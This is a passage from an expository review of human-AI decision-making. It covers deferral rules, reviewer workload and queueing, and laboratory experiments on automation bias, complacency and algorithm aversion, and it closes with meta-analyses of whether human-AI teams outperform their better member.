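Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, worked out how accurate decisions should be when a rule chooses between a person's answer and a machine's. The rule accepts the machine's answer when the machine's confidence is above the level at which it is as likely to be right as the person, and uses the person's answer below that level. The combined accuracy depends on the accuracy of both and on the machine's metacognitive sensitivity, meaning how reliably it is more confident when right than when wrong.

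By their formula, an operator can do better with the less accurate of two programs. For example, suppose an operator is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. One program is also right 80% of the time, but a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 64% of the time. Together, the operator and this program are right about 83% of the time. A second program is right only 75% of the time, but its correct answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones in 92% of such comparisons. With this program, the same operator reaches about 90%, because its confidence is a better guide to when its answer should be ignored. A plant that buys diagnostic software on accuracy alone could therefore choose the program that gives worse results when combined with its operators.

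Li and Steyvers checked the formula by pairing 20 versions of image-recognition software with people who had already labelled the same distorted photographs, for a total of 4,000 pairs. Predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.92. A computer combined the answers afterwards, so the result shows what information the two sets of judgements contain, but not how the participants would have used the software's advice if they had seen it. Laboratory experiments on reliance measure how people use such advice.

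### Tired experts and full queues

The early deferral methods assume that the person performs equally well all day and is always available. Several papers from 2026 drop one or both assumptions.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their rule for deciding when to defer to a person compares the machine's accuracy with the person's at that moment. It learns how the person's accuracy usually changes over a session and also uses whether their recent answers were right. On small photographs, with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators, it scored 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than a rule that ignored time. The gains were similar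 when the annotators' real answers were replayed, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from knowing the usual pattern. Withholding all information about the person's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. For a test on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took a fatigue curve from a study of radiologists and exaggerated it to make differences between the methods visible. The gains in that test show that the method can respond to fatigue, but a hospital should not expect gains of the same size.

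In that work fatigue depends on the time, but in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) it depends on how many cases the software has already sent to the person. Simulated experts improve briefly as they warm up and then get worse, so each case sent to the person affects their accuracy on later ones. The software may therefore do better to keep a moderately hard case and save the person for a harder one. The designer sets upper and lower limits on the person's workload, and training penalises the software for going outside them.

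Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a queue. In their model, software should defer an answer only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which includes the review itself and the extra delay for every case waiting behind it. As the queue grows, the software should keep answers that it would have sent to an expert when the queue was shorter. In their main experiments, an error cost 1 unit, a review 0.25, and each waiting case 0.03 per round, with a 35% chance that the experts finished a case in any round. With these values, the software should never defer an answer with more than about a 69% chance of being right, even if the queue is empty.

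They also assumed that the experts are always right. With the operator in the worked example, who is right on 75% of the hard cases, deferral would be worth less and the cut-off would be lower.

According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most methods that account for limited capacity learn their assignment rule in advance from stored records. The paper's method instead learns during operation which cases each person or machine handles well, while keeping each within a long-run capacity limit.

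### How many reviewers a plant needs

If software handles 500 cases an hour and defers the hardest 20%, people receive 100 an hour. At three minutes each, those cases take 300 minutes of work, so five people would have to work without a pause.

Five is too few in practice. Cases arrive irregularly, and a team that is busy 100% of the time can never catch up after a bad quarter of an hour. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory:

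average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × average time per case

Here ρ is utilisation, the share of the team's capacity in use, and v measures how much review times vary. The formula treats the team as one fast worker, so the average time per case for six people is half a minute. If the standard deviation of review times equals their average, v is 1 and the waits for a team of six are as follows.

| Cases arriving per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before review |
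|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 2.5 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 5.5 minutes |
| 115 | 96% | 11.5 minutes |
| 118 | 98% | 29.5 minutes |
| 120 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Cases would wait slightly less than this with six separate reviewers, but the pattern is the same. An 18% increase in work makes the wait about twelve times as long.

Deferrals can surge even when the total number of cases stays the same. If a change of solvent makes 30% of the cases hard instead of 20%, the software defers 150 an hour. Six people can review 120, so the backlog grows by 30 an hour and reaches 60 after two hours. A new case then waits about half an hour, which is too long if a damaged bearing fails in ten minutes. When conditions return to normal, the team can review only 20 extra cases an hour, so it needs three hours to clear the backlog.

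Reviewers can also keep up by working faster, but this lowers c if their job is to check the machine's answers. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the chance of missing an error falls steeply over the first moments of a review and then levels off, because some errors can't be found however long the review lasts. Suppose half of the software's errors can't be found and a three-minute review gives c = 0.40. Six people facing 150 cases an hour would have to cut reviews to two minutes to bring utilisation back to 83%. On the assumed curve, c then falls to about 0.33. In the original example of 1,000 alarms, corrections drop from 40 to 33, and if f stays at 0.05, the total falls from 895 to 888.

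The value of f may not stay the same, because an operator who accepts more answers without looking at them also changes fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The combined accuracy then moves towards that of the machine alone, which is lower wherever the operator's review was improving accuracy.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one case delays all the others, so as the queue grows, a sensible reviewer checks only the riskier outputs and spends less time on each. If a manager tells staff to be more careful during a surge, following that instruction will lengthen the queue.

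Errors that get through review can also add to the team's workload. With a = 0.90 and c = 0.40, six of every 100 reviewed answers still contain one of the software's errors. If the same team has to fix these errors and each takes an hour, 100 reviews an hour create six hours of repair work every hour, and the plant needs at least eleven people instead of five.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

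All these calculations need numbers that a plant may not have. Measuring c requires finding out which of the algorithm's answers were wrong, and a good algorithm makes few errors. At 99% accuracy, 1,000 cases contain about ten errors. If an operator corrects four of them, the true c could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Estimating c to within about ten percentage points either way takes roughly 10,000 cases.

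A system that defers some cases to people also learns mainly about those cases. Saketos and colleagues point out that if it overestimates its accuracy on some type of case, it stops deferring that type and never receives the answers that would correct the estimate. Their method therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of the machine's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. The machine's own confidence is not a safe substitute for these reviews. The researchers had language models answer each question 20 times and used agreement among the answers to measure confidence. On medical exam questions, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right 79% of the time and the smaller 68%.

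**Stable human behaviour.** c and f describe a person working with a particular display, workload and algorithm, and can change when any of these changes. Even models of real workplaces often assume that behaviour stays the same. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) models a reading queue in which software moves scans with suspected blood clots in the lung to the front. Nobody knew whether the software would change how long radiologists took over each scan, so the model used reading times from before the software was introduced.

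Another approach avoids averages. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, build a simplified model of a computer-simulated driver and then search for a controller that stays safe whatever the modelled driver does. This protects against rare behaviour that an average would hide, but only if the model includes that behaviour.

If a person is wrong on 17% of cases, an algorithm is wrong on 10%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1.7% of cases. A rule that always chose the correct answer when either had it would then be right on 98.3% of cases. If instead the person makes every error that the algorithm makes, no rule for choosing between them can be right on more than 90%.

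Real pairs fall somewhere in between, partly because some cases are hard for everyone. The earlier example with the less accurate program uses the operator's answer on about 37% of cases and assumes that the operator is right on 80% of them, as on the rest. If those cases are also harder for the operator, who gets only 65% of them right, the combined score falls from about 90% to 84%. Li and Steyvers cite earlier work by Steyvers and others, which found that a combination can beat both members only if their accuracies are close enough, and that how close they must be depends on how strongly their confidence is correlated.

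Designers have some influence over whether an operator and the software make the same errors. An operator who reads the same vibration trace as the software will tend to be misled by the same faulty sensor. Listening to the bearing directly gives the operator a separate source of evidence.

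## Laboratory experiments on following and rejecting automated advice

An operator who can hear a bearing has evidence that the software lacks, but that evidence helps only if the operator still listens after the software displays a diagnosis. Psychologists test whether people keep using their own evidence by giving them an automated aid, making it fail at chosen moments and recording what they do. They usually compare people who have different aids, or no aid, on the same events.

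### Missing faults that the automation misses

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. NASA's aviation incident reporting system already used the word as a category when Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They reported what they called the first empirical evidence of complacency's effect on performance, from two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer.

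*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first experiment, in which 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks by hand while automation monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a fault pushed a gauge's pointer off centre. If the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Participants knew that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

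Half the participants had steady automation, which caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 faults throughout. The other half had automation that alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. Both groups started out about equally good at catching faults the automation missed, but the steady group did significantly worse from the second ten-minute block onwards. The alternating group was catching more than 80% of them after the fourth block. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The steady group then improved but still did not catch up.

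Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that this happened because people using automation with constant reliability settle early on a view of how it behaves and then stop revising it. Practice does not explain the result, because people whose automation always missed seven faults in 16 had more failures to practise on than people whose automation alternated between missing two and missing seven, and still did worse. Nor were they neglecting the gauges to do better at the other tasks, since tracking and fuel management were equally good with both kinds of automation.

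There was no significant difference between steady automation that caught 14 faults and steady automation that caught nine. Only about six people used each version, so this is weak evidence that reliability doesn't matter.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whatever the pattern of reliability. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having something else to do. The result also limits Bainbridge's prediction that attention to a quiet display fails within about half an hour, although the display in the first experiment was not very quiet, since gauges went wrong about every 40 seconds.

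### Acting on a wrong prompt

An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, and a commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both in a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the method. Eighty undergraduates tracked a target, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that was meant to announce each event and recommend a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and recommended the wrong action six times. The students who used it knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

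Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong prompts, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Only one aided student followed none of the six wrong prompts, and 23% followed all six.

These students trusted the aid too little, so excessive trust does not explain why they followed its advice. When the aid recommended an action, it was right 94% of the time, but the students guessed 82% on average. They were following advice that they expected to be wrong nearly one time in five. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists other explanations that Skitka and her colleagues considered, including a preference for minimal mental effort, reduced effort when sharing a task, and deference to the computer as an authority.

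According to the totals in Skitka's report, participants with the aid did better overall than those without it. The published abstract reports the opposite, which is true of the events on which the aid failed.

| Events | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.64 | 11.83 |
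| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the others, so they did better overall. The experiment therefore showed both augmentation and automation bias. It showed barely any synergy, because a machine that carried out every prompt would have been right 88 times, only slightly less often than the students with the aid. The students corrected 47% of the aid's errors and failed to respond correctly to 5.6% of its correct prompts. The ratio of these rates is 8.3, just above the 7.3 needed to meet the review condition.

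A plant would still have reason to worry about the 12 failures if a silent alarm led to a wrecked pump, while an ordinary event led only to a late button press.

Professional pilots make similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested pilots of aircraft with electronic displays. When these pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so operators' accounts of what they checked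 are unreliable.

### Incomplete checks and inattentive ones

An operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis of "worn bearing" may never have opened the vibration trace, may have opened it but skipped the temperature, or may have looked at both and failed to use them. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguished these cases by hiding each reading until the participant clicked on it and recording which ones each person opened.

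The participants were engineering students who supervised a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. When an alarm sounded, they had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the matching repair. They trained for 4.5 hours the day before the experiment. In the first experiment, 42 students had an aid that supplied a diagnosis and 14 had no aid. The students with the aid knew it was not perfect, and the researchers explicitly warned them to check it.

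After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students using the aid (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 working without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. On the other faults, students with the aid were correct about 100% of the time, compared with about 91% for those without it.

Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to detect the error. The other seven had not opened them all. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, whereas those who accepted the diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than usual.

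To find out what had happened in those 11 cases, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had been. This time 11 students accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower.
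- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Manzey and colleagues called the second pattern "looking-but-not-seeing". Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble recalling the readings. The numbers are tiny, and a student who has just accepted a diagnosis may remember the readings as fitting it. But the reading times from the first experiment, which don't depend on memory, also suggest inattention.

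A plant could disable the "accept" button until the operator has opened every relevant screen. In these experiments, that rule could have prevented at most seven of the 18 errors in the first group and six of the 11 in the second. The students who made the other errors had already opened every relevant screen.

### How success and a first failure change checking

Students in the first experiment opened fewer readings as time went on, but they dropped mainly those that were useful but not essential, and kept opening about 93.5% of the essential ones. This is closer to learning the job than to growing complacent. They skipped more of the essential checks when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of these checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest, which required them to operate part of the system and watch what happened.

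In the second experiment, half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen an early failure accepted the final error, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. During the correct diagnoses, the students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the essential readings, while the others opened 92.0%, and they did not take significantly longer to do so.

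The students' trust rose while the aid was right, dropped sharply after a single failure, and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their extra checking continued even as trust recovered, so a manager who surveyed them at the end without reading the log would have wrongly concluded that the effect of the early failure had largely worn off.

A long run of success had less effect than Manzey and colleagues expected. Among students who had seen no failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 after 20. The difference could easily be chance, but it does not support the idea that each success makes people more likely to accept the next error. The whole run lasted only two hours, though, while an operator may work with the same software for years.

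None of these error rates should go into a risk calculation for a real plant. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by Bahner and others in which students supervised a simulated life-support system with a similar aid. In one, 21% of the students accepted a wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75% did.

### Rejecting advice that is right

Operators also ignore automation that would have helped them. *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, calls this disuse and identifies false alarms as a common cause. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose an alarm detects 95% of failing pumps and also sounds for 5% of healthy ones. If ten pumps in 1,000 are failing, the alarm will sound for nine or ten of them and for about 50 healthy pumps, so roughly five alarms in six will be false. An operator has good reason to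 stop responding to every such alarm, but may then miss a pump that is failing.

Algorithm aversion is harder to justify, because it means rejecting an algorithm that is more accurate than one's own judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies using forecasting tasks, such as predicting how well business students would do on their course. Participants first saw the forecasts and results of an algorithm, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether to tie their bonus to the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite several later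 papers with the same finding.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgement instead of another person's. Professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

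These two results conflict less than the titles suggest. Participants in the aversion experiments had watched the algorithm make mistakes, on a task where every forecaster is sometimes wrong, while those in the appreciation experiments had not. Participants in the aversion experiments also had to choose one source for all the coming forecasts, so they could not accept the algorithm's good forecasts and reject its bad ones.

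Manzey's students also reacted strongly to a single failure, but they could use readings to check whether each new diagnosis was right. Their suspicion led them to check, which made them more accurate. A forecaster with no such readings can act on suspicion only by going back to their own judgement, which is worse than the algorithm's. Distrust therefore reduces accuracy unless people can easily test the advice.

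Operators follow wrong advice most readily when they are busy, have not yet seen the aid fail and would need effort to check it. They reject correct advice when they have seen errors or false alarms, are confident in their own expertise and must accept or refuse the algorithm as a whole. The same operator can do both in one shift, ignoring a real vibration alarm because it sounds every hour and accepting a wrong diagnosis because the diagnostic aid has never been wrong before.

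### Experiments with recent AI

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published since 2015. They concluded that excessive trust and limited attention only partly explain automation bias. Whether people accept an AI's answer also depends on how much they know about AI and the task, how hard the answer is to verify, and how complicated its explanation is. Because the studies used very different tasks and measures, the review is better for identifying possible causes than for ranking them.

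Unlike older aids, language models can give a fluent answer to almost any question. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026), of the Wharton School, gave people reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, along with a chatbot they could consult. The researchers secretly controlled whether the chatbot answered correctly. People did better than those without a chatbot when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Having the chatbot also made them more confident, even when they had made mistakes. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Paying people for correct answers and immediately telling them whether they were right weakened the effect but did not remove it.

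The newer experiments, which used a chatbot, found much the same pattern as Skitka's experiments with an automated aid in the 1990s. They randomised whether the chatbot was right, so they show clearly that its errors caused participants to answer wrongly. They are less informative about operators, who can compare the software's output with their instruments, whereas participants could check an answer only by solving the puzzle themselves.

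### Tests of remedies

Warnings alone do little. Skitka's students knew that the aid was fallible, and Manzey's had explicit instructions to check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also trained people specifically about automation bias, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because a trained person can question a wrong prompt but sees no prompt when the aid misses an event. In the same experiment, two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, so adding a colleague who relies on the same aid is an expensive remedy.

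Letting people experience a failure works better, judging by Manzey's second experiment, where errors fell from nine to two. The students who met the early failure did not take significantly longer to check, so the approach seems to add little operating time. But the training has to include realistic failures, and the early failure lowered trust in an aid that was nearly always right. The experiment also used the same type of failure twice, so an operator who has met a wrong diagnosis may be no better prepared for an alarm that never sounds.

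Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they were, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same association among students and commercial pilots. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case adding accountability to a job description won't increase either. The results were more encouraging in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, where 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability removed the difference.

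Aghazadeh and colleagues point out that people examine information more critically when they are accountable. If people also judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's, accountability could lead operators to reject good advice more often. Researchers would not detect this if they counted only the errors that operators accepted.

Software suppliers most readily offer explanations as a remedy, but the experiments give little reason to rely on them. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. A plausible paragraph about bearing wear makes a pump diagnosis more persuasive, but it is not evidence that the bearing is worn unless the operator can compare it with something. Explanations also take time to read. The next section covers pooled results,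 which give a broader test.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that displaying an AI's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was likely to be right and less when it was not. The joint decisions were no more accurate, however, because people had little knowledge that the AI lacked and could not do much better on the cases where it was unsure. Displayed confidence also reduces accuracy when it is wrong, because it encourages operators to relax over the cases they should check.

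Requiring people to answer before they see the software's answer is a direct way to counter the inattention. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other designs that interrupt quick acceptance, such as making people wait for the recommendation or ask for it. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong recommendations more than explanations did, but people liked them least, and they mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. In a control room, the main drawback would be delay. If an independent diagnosis takes two minutes and the software's takes none, requiring one for every alarm gives up most of the speed the plant bought the software for. A plant could limit the rule to alarms where an error is expensive and the process can wait.

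*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) examined the opposite problem, in which people reject an algorithm's advice. Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even if they could change each one only slightly. Their own forecasts improved because the alternative had been to ignore the algorithm. A tight limit on adjustment protects accuracy on ordinary cases, but it would also stop an operator from correcting a large error.

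### When following the aid is reasonable

An operator can accept a wrong diagnosis without being careless, because a check can cost more than it saves. Suppose a check exposes half of the software's wrong diagnoses, each undetected error costs £2,000 and the operator never overrules a correct diagnosis. If the software is wrong on one alarm in 100, each check saves £10 on average (0.01 × 0.5 × £2,000), which easily covers two minutes of an operator's time. If the software is wrong on one alarm in 5,000, each check saves only 20p on average. The check probably costs more than that, so skipping it is the better policy even though the operator will occasionally accept an error.

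To demonstrate bias, an experiment has to show that people gave the aid more weight than the other evidence warranted. Skitka's experiment comes close, because the gauges were always right and people could read one at a glance. Parasuraman's does too, because neglecting the gauges didn't improve performance on the other tasks. If researchers count only the times people accepted wrong advice, without measuring how much time or attention checking took or recording how people treated correct advice, they can't distinguish bias from a sensible policy that happened to fail on the trial they chose.

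Skitka's participants took part for course credit and Manzey's received €70 for completing the study, so missing an error had little consequence for them. People might check more carefully if an error could wreck a pump. But real operators also use software that fails far less often than these aids did, so each check is less likely to find anything, which could lead them to check less. Either effect could be stronger, so we can't safely assume that real operators are either more or less careful than students.

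Professional experience helps only partly, judging by the pilots who shut down a healthy engine. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong suggestions that appeared to come from an AI made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although accuracy fell least among the most experienced. Students' results are probably a fair guide to the kinds of error operators make, but not to how often they make them. Manzey and colleagues noted that effects that take months or years to develop at work had only a few hours to appear in their laboratory, and that they could not tell how much this had changed the size of the effects they found.

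## Pooled results on whether human-AI teams beat their better member

The result of a single experiment on automated advice may be due to an unusual task, aid or group of participants. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect and identify which features of an experiment go with larger or smaller effects. Two large meta-analyses of people working with AI found that people usually do better with AI than without it, but that the person and the AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone.

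### Two comparisons from one experiment

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked online workers to read 30 hotel reviews and decide whether a real guest had written each one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use the results as an example. People working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The combination showed augmentation, because it was 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but not synergy, because it was four points less accurate than the AI alone.

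Experiments measure performance in different units, such as accuracy, minutes or quality ratings, so a meta-analysis first converts each difference to a common scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, with a small correction for sample size. If the standard deviation in the review task were 10 points, g would be about 1.4 for augmentation and −0.4 for synergy.

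The meta-analysis then averages these values, giving more weight to more precise experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues used a model that allows the true effect to differ between experiments and groups results from the same experiment, so an experiment with twelve versions of an aid doesn't count as twelve independent experiments.

For synergy, the comparison is with whichever member did better in that experiment, which may be the person in one and the AI in another. Averages can therefore look contradictory, as they do when an invented second task joins the review task:

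| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over person | Gain over AI | Gain over the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Invented task | 80% | 60% | 78% | −2 | +18 | −2 |
| Average | | | | +6 | +7 | −3 |

On average, the combination beats both the person and the AI, but a manager choosing on accuracy would not use it for either task. The 2024 results had the same pattern. The combination beat people by 0.64 and AI by 0.30, though the second difference could have been chance, and it fell 0.23 short of the better member.

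### What the 2024 analysis found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 effect sizes. The 95% confidence interval was 0.53 to 0.74 for augmentation and −0.39 to −0.07 for synergy. Small studies tended to report larger augmentation, possibly because studies that found none went unpublished, so the pooled augmentation estimate of 0.64 may be too high. The synergy results did not show this pattern.

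Average synergy was −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a set of options or gave a number, and 0.19 in creation tasks, where they wrote or made something. Diagnosing a pump fault, for example, is a decision task, while writing the repair procedure is a creation task. The difference was statistically significant, but only 34 effects came from creation tasks, and their true average could be zero or slightly negative. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks mix work that needs human insight with routine drafting that an AI can do well.

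Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a larger difference. Synergy averaged 0.46 where people were better and −0.54 where the AI was better. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* quotes Malone's explanation that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A person checking a more accurate algorithm also has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change wrongly, which points to lower synergy when the AI is better.

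Cabrera and colleagues ran two other tasks with the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%. When people identified birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, as this explanation predicts. When people classified satellite images, they were right about 90% of the time alone, and adding the AI made no significant difference. Being better than the AI was evidently not enough to produce synergy. People who already scored 90% had little room to improve and may have had little to learn from a less accurate AI.

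Part of the negative average comes from the method. When a person and an AI are equally good, one still scores higher by luck, and the analysis compares the team with that higher score. With 25 people in a group and an exactly known AI score, this lowers measured synergy by about 0.08 on average. The bias almost disappears when one member is much better, so it cannot account for −0.54.

Explanations of the AI's answers made no significant difference to augmentation or synergy, and neither did displaying its confidence.

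### The 2026 update on generative AI

Few of those experiments involved generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered only generative AI and used AI agents to find papers, select the eligible ones and extract the results. The system repeats this on a schedule as new papers appear. The table shows its October 2026 results beside the earlier ones, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

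| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effects behind that average | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effects behind that average | 370 | 171 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on one generation of AI. Their intervals for synergy overlap, so the results do not show that generative AI made the shortfall worse.

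Only 171 of the 1,955 effects, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. The 2024 analysis excluded papers without one, but the update accepted them. Most of the newer experiments therefore can't show whether the person added anything to the AI's work, and the averages for augmentation and synergy come largely from different experiments. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone on tasks they already expect it to do well, which would lower average synergy. The synergy figure comes from 54 experiments, and excluding eight outliers reduces it to −0.20.

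AI agents made a review of this size practical, but the checks on their work were small. Vaccaro and colleagues audited 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also had an agent built on another company's model check samples of 30. This second agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted results.

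Even if the auditing agent never missed an error, finding none in 30 papers would be consistent with errors in up to about 10% of papers, or roughly 40 of the 420. Two models can also misread the same badly laid out table in the same way. Random errors in 40 papers would probably change the augmentation average very little. They could matter more for synergy, where a swapped label for "AI alone" in a few of the 54 experiments would change the baseline.

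### Whether dividing the task helps

In the update, synergy (p = 0.031) and augmentation (p = 0.005) were both higher in experiments that divided the work between person and AI, for example by giving them different subtasks. Designers who assign each function to the better performer would expect this, but the experiments in the 420 papers were not randomly assigned to divide the work. Researchers may divide a task mainly when some parts suit people and others suit machines, and such tasks might have produced good results under any arrangement.

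The analysis also tested each feature separately, so it could not distinguish the effect of dividing the work from the effect of other features, such as recruiting professionals. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of features they tested. If ten features had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.031 or lower would be about 27%.

The 2024 analysis had only four effects of this kind, from three experiments that divided the work quite differently:

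- Physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave the AI feedback, which it used in its assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.
- Software classified the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be and left the rest to people. The two together were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the software alone.
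- An AI drafted summaries and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, which was better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

The image experiment tested deferral with real people and found the synergy that the mathematics predicts when software can tell which cases to hand over. The summaries illustrate the risk that dividing a task gives the weaker member the most important part. The four effects averaged a synergy of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they cannot settle the question. Randomly assigning the same engineers to a divided or undivided version of one task would provide much better evidence.

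MIT Sloan reports that Malone emphasizes redesigning the whole process more than dividing subtasks. The meta-analyses can't test that advice, because in nearly all the systems in the 2024 set, people and AI judged the same complete case.

### Whether participants had a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. They went back to the 74 studies and recorded how each one was run. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten studies told participants whether their answers were right.

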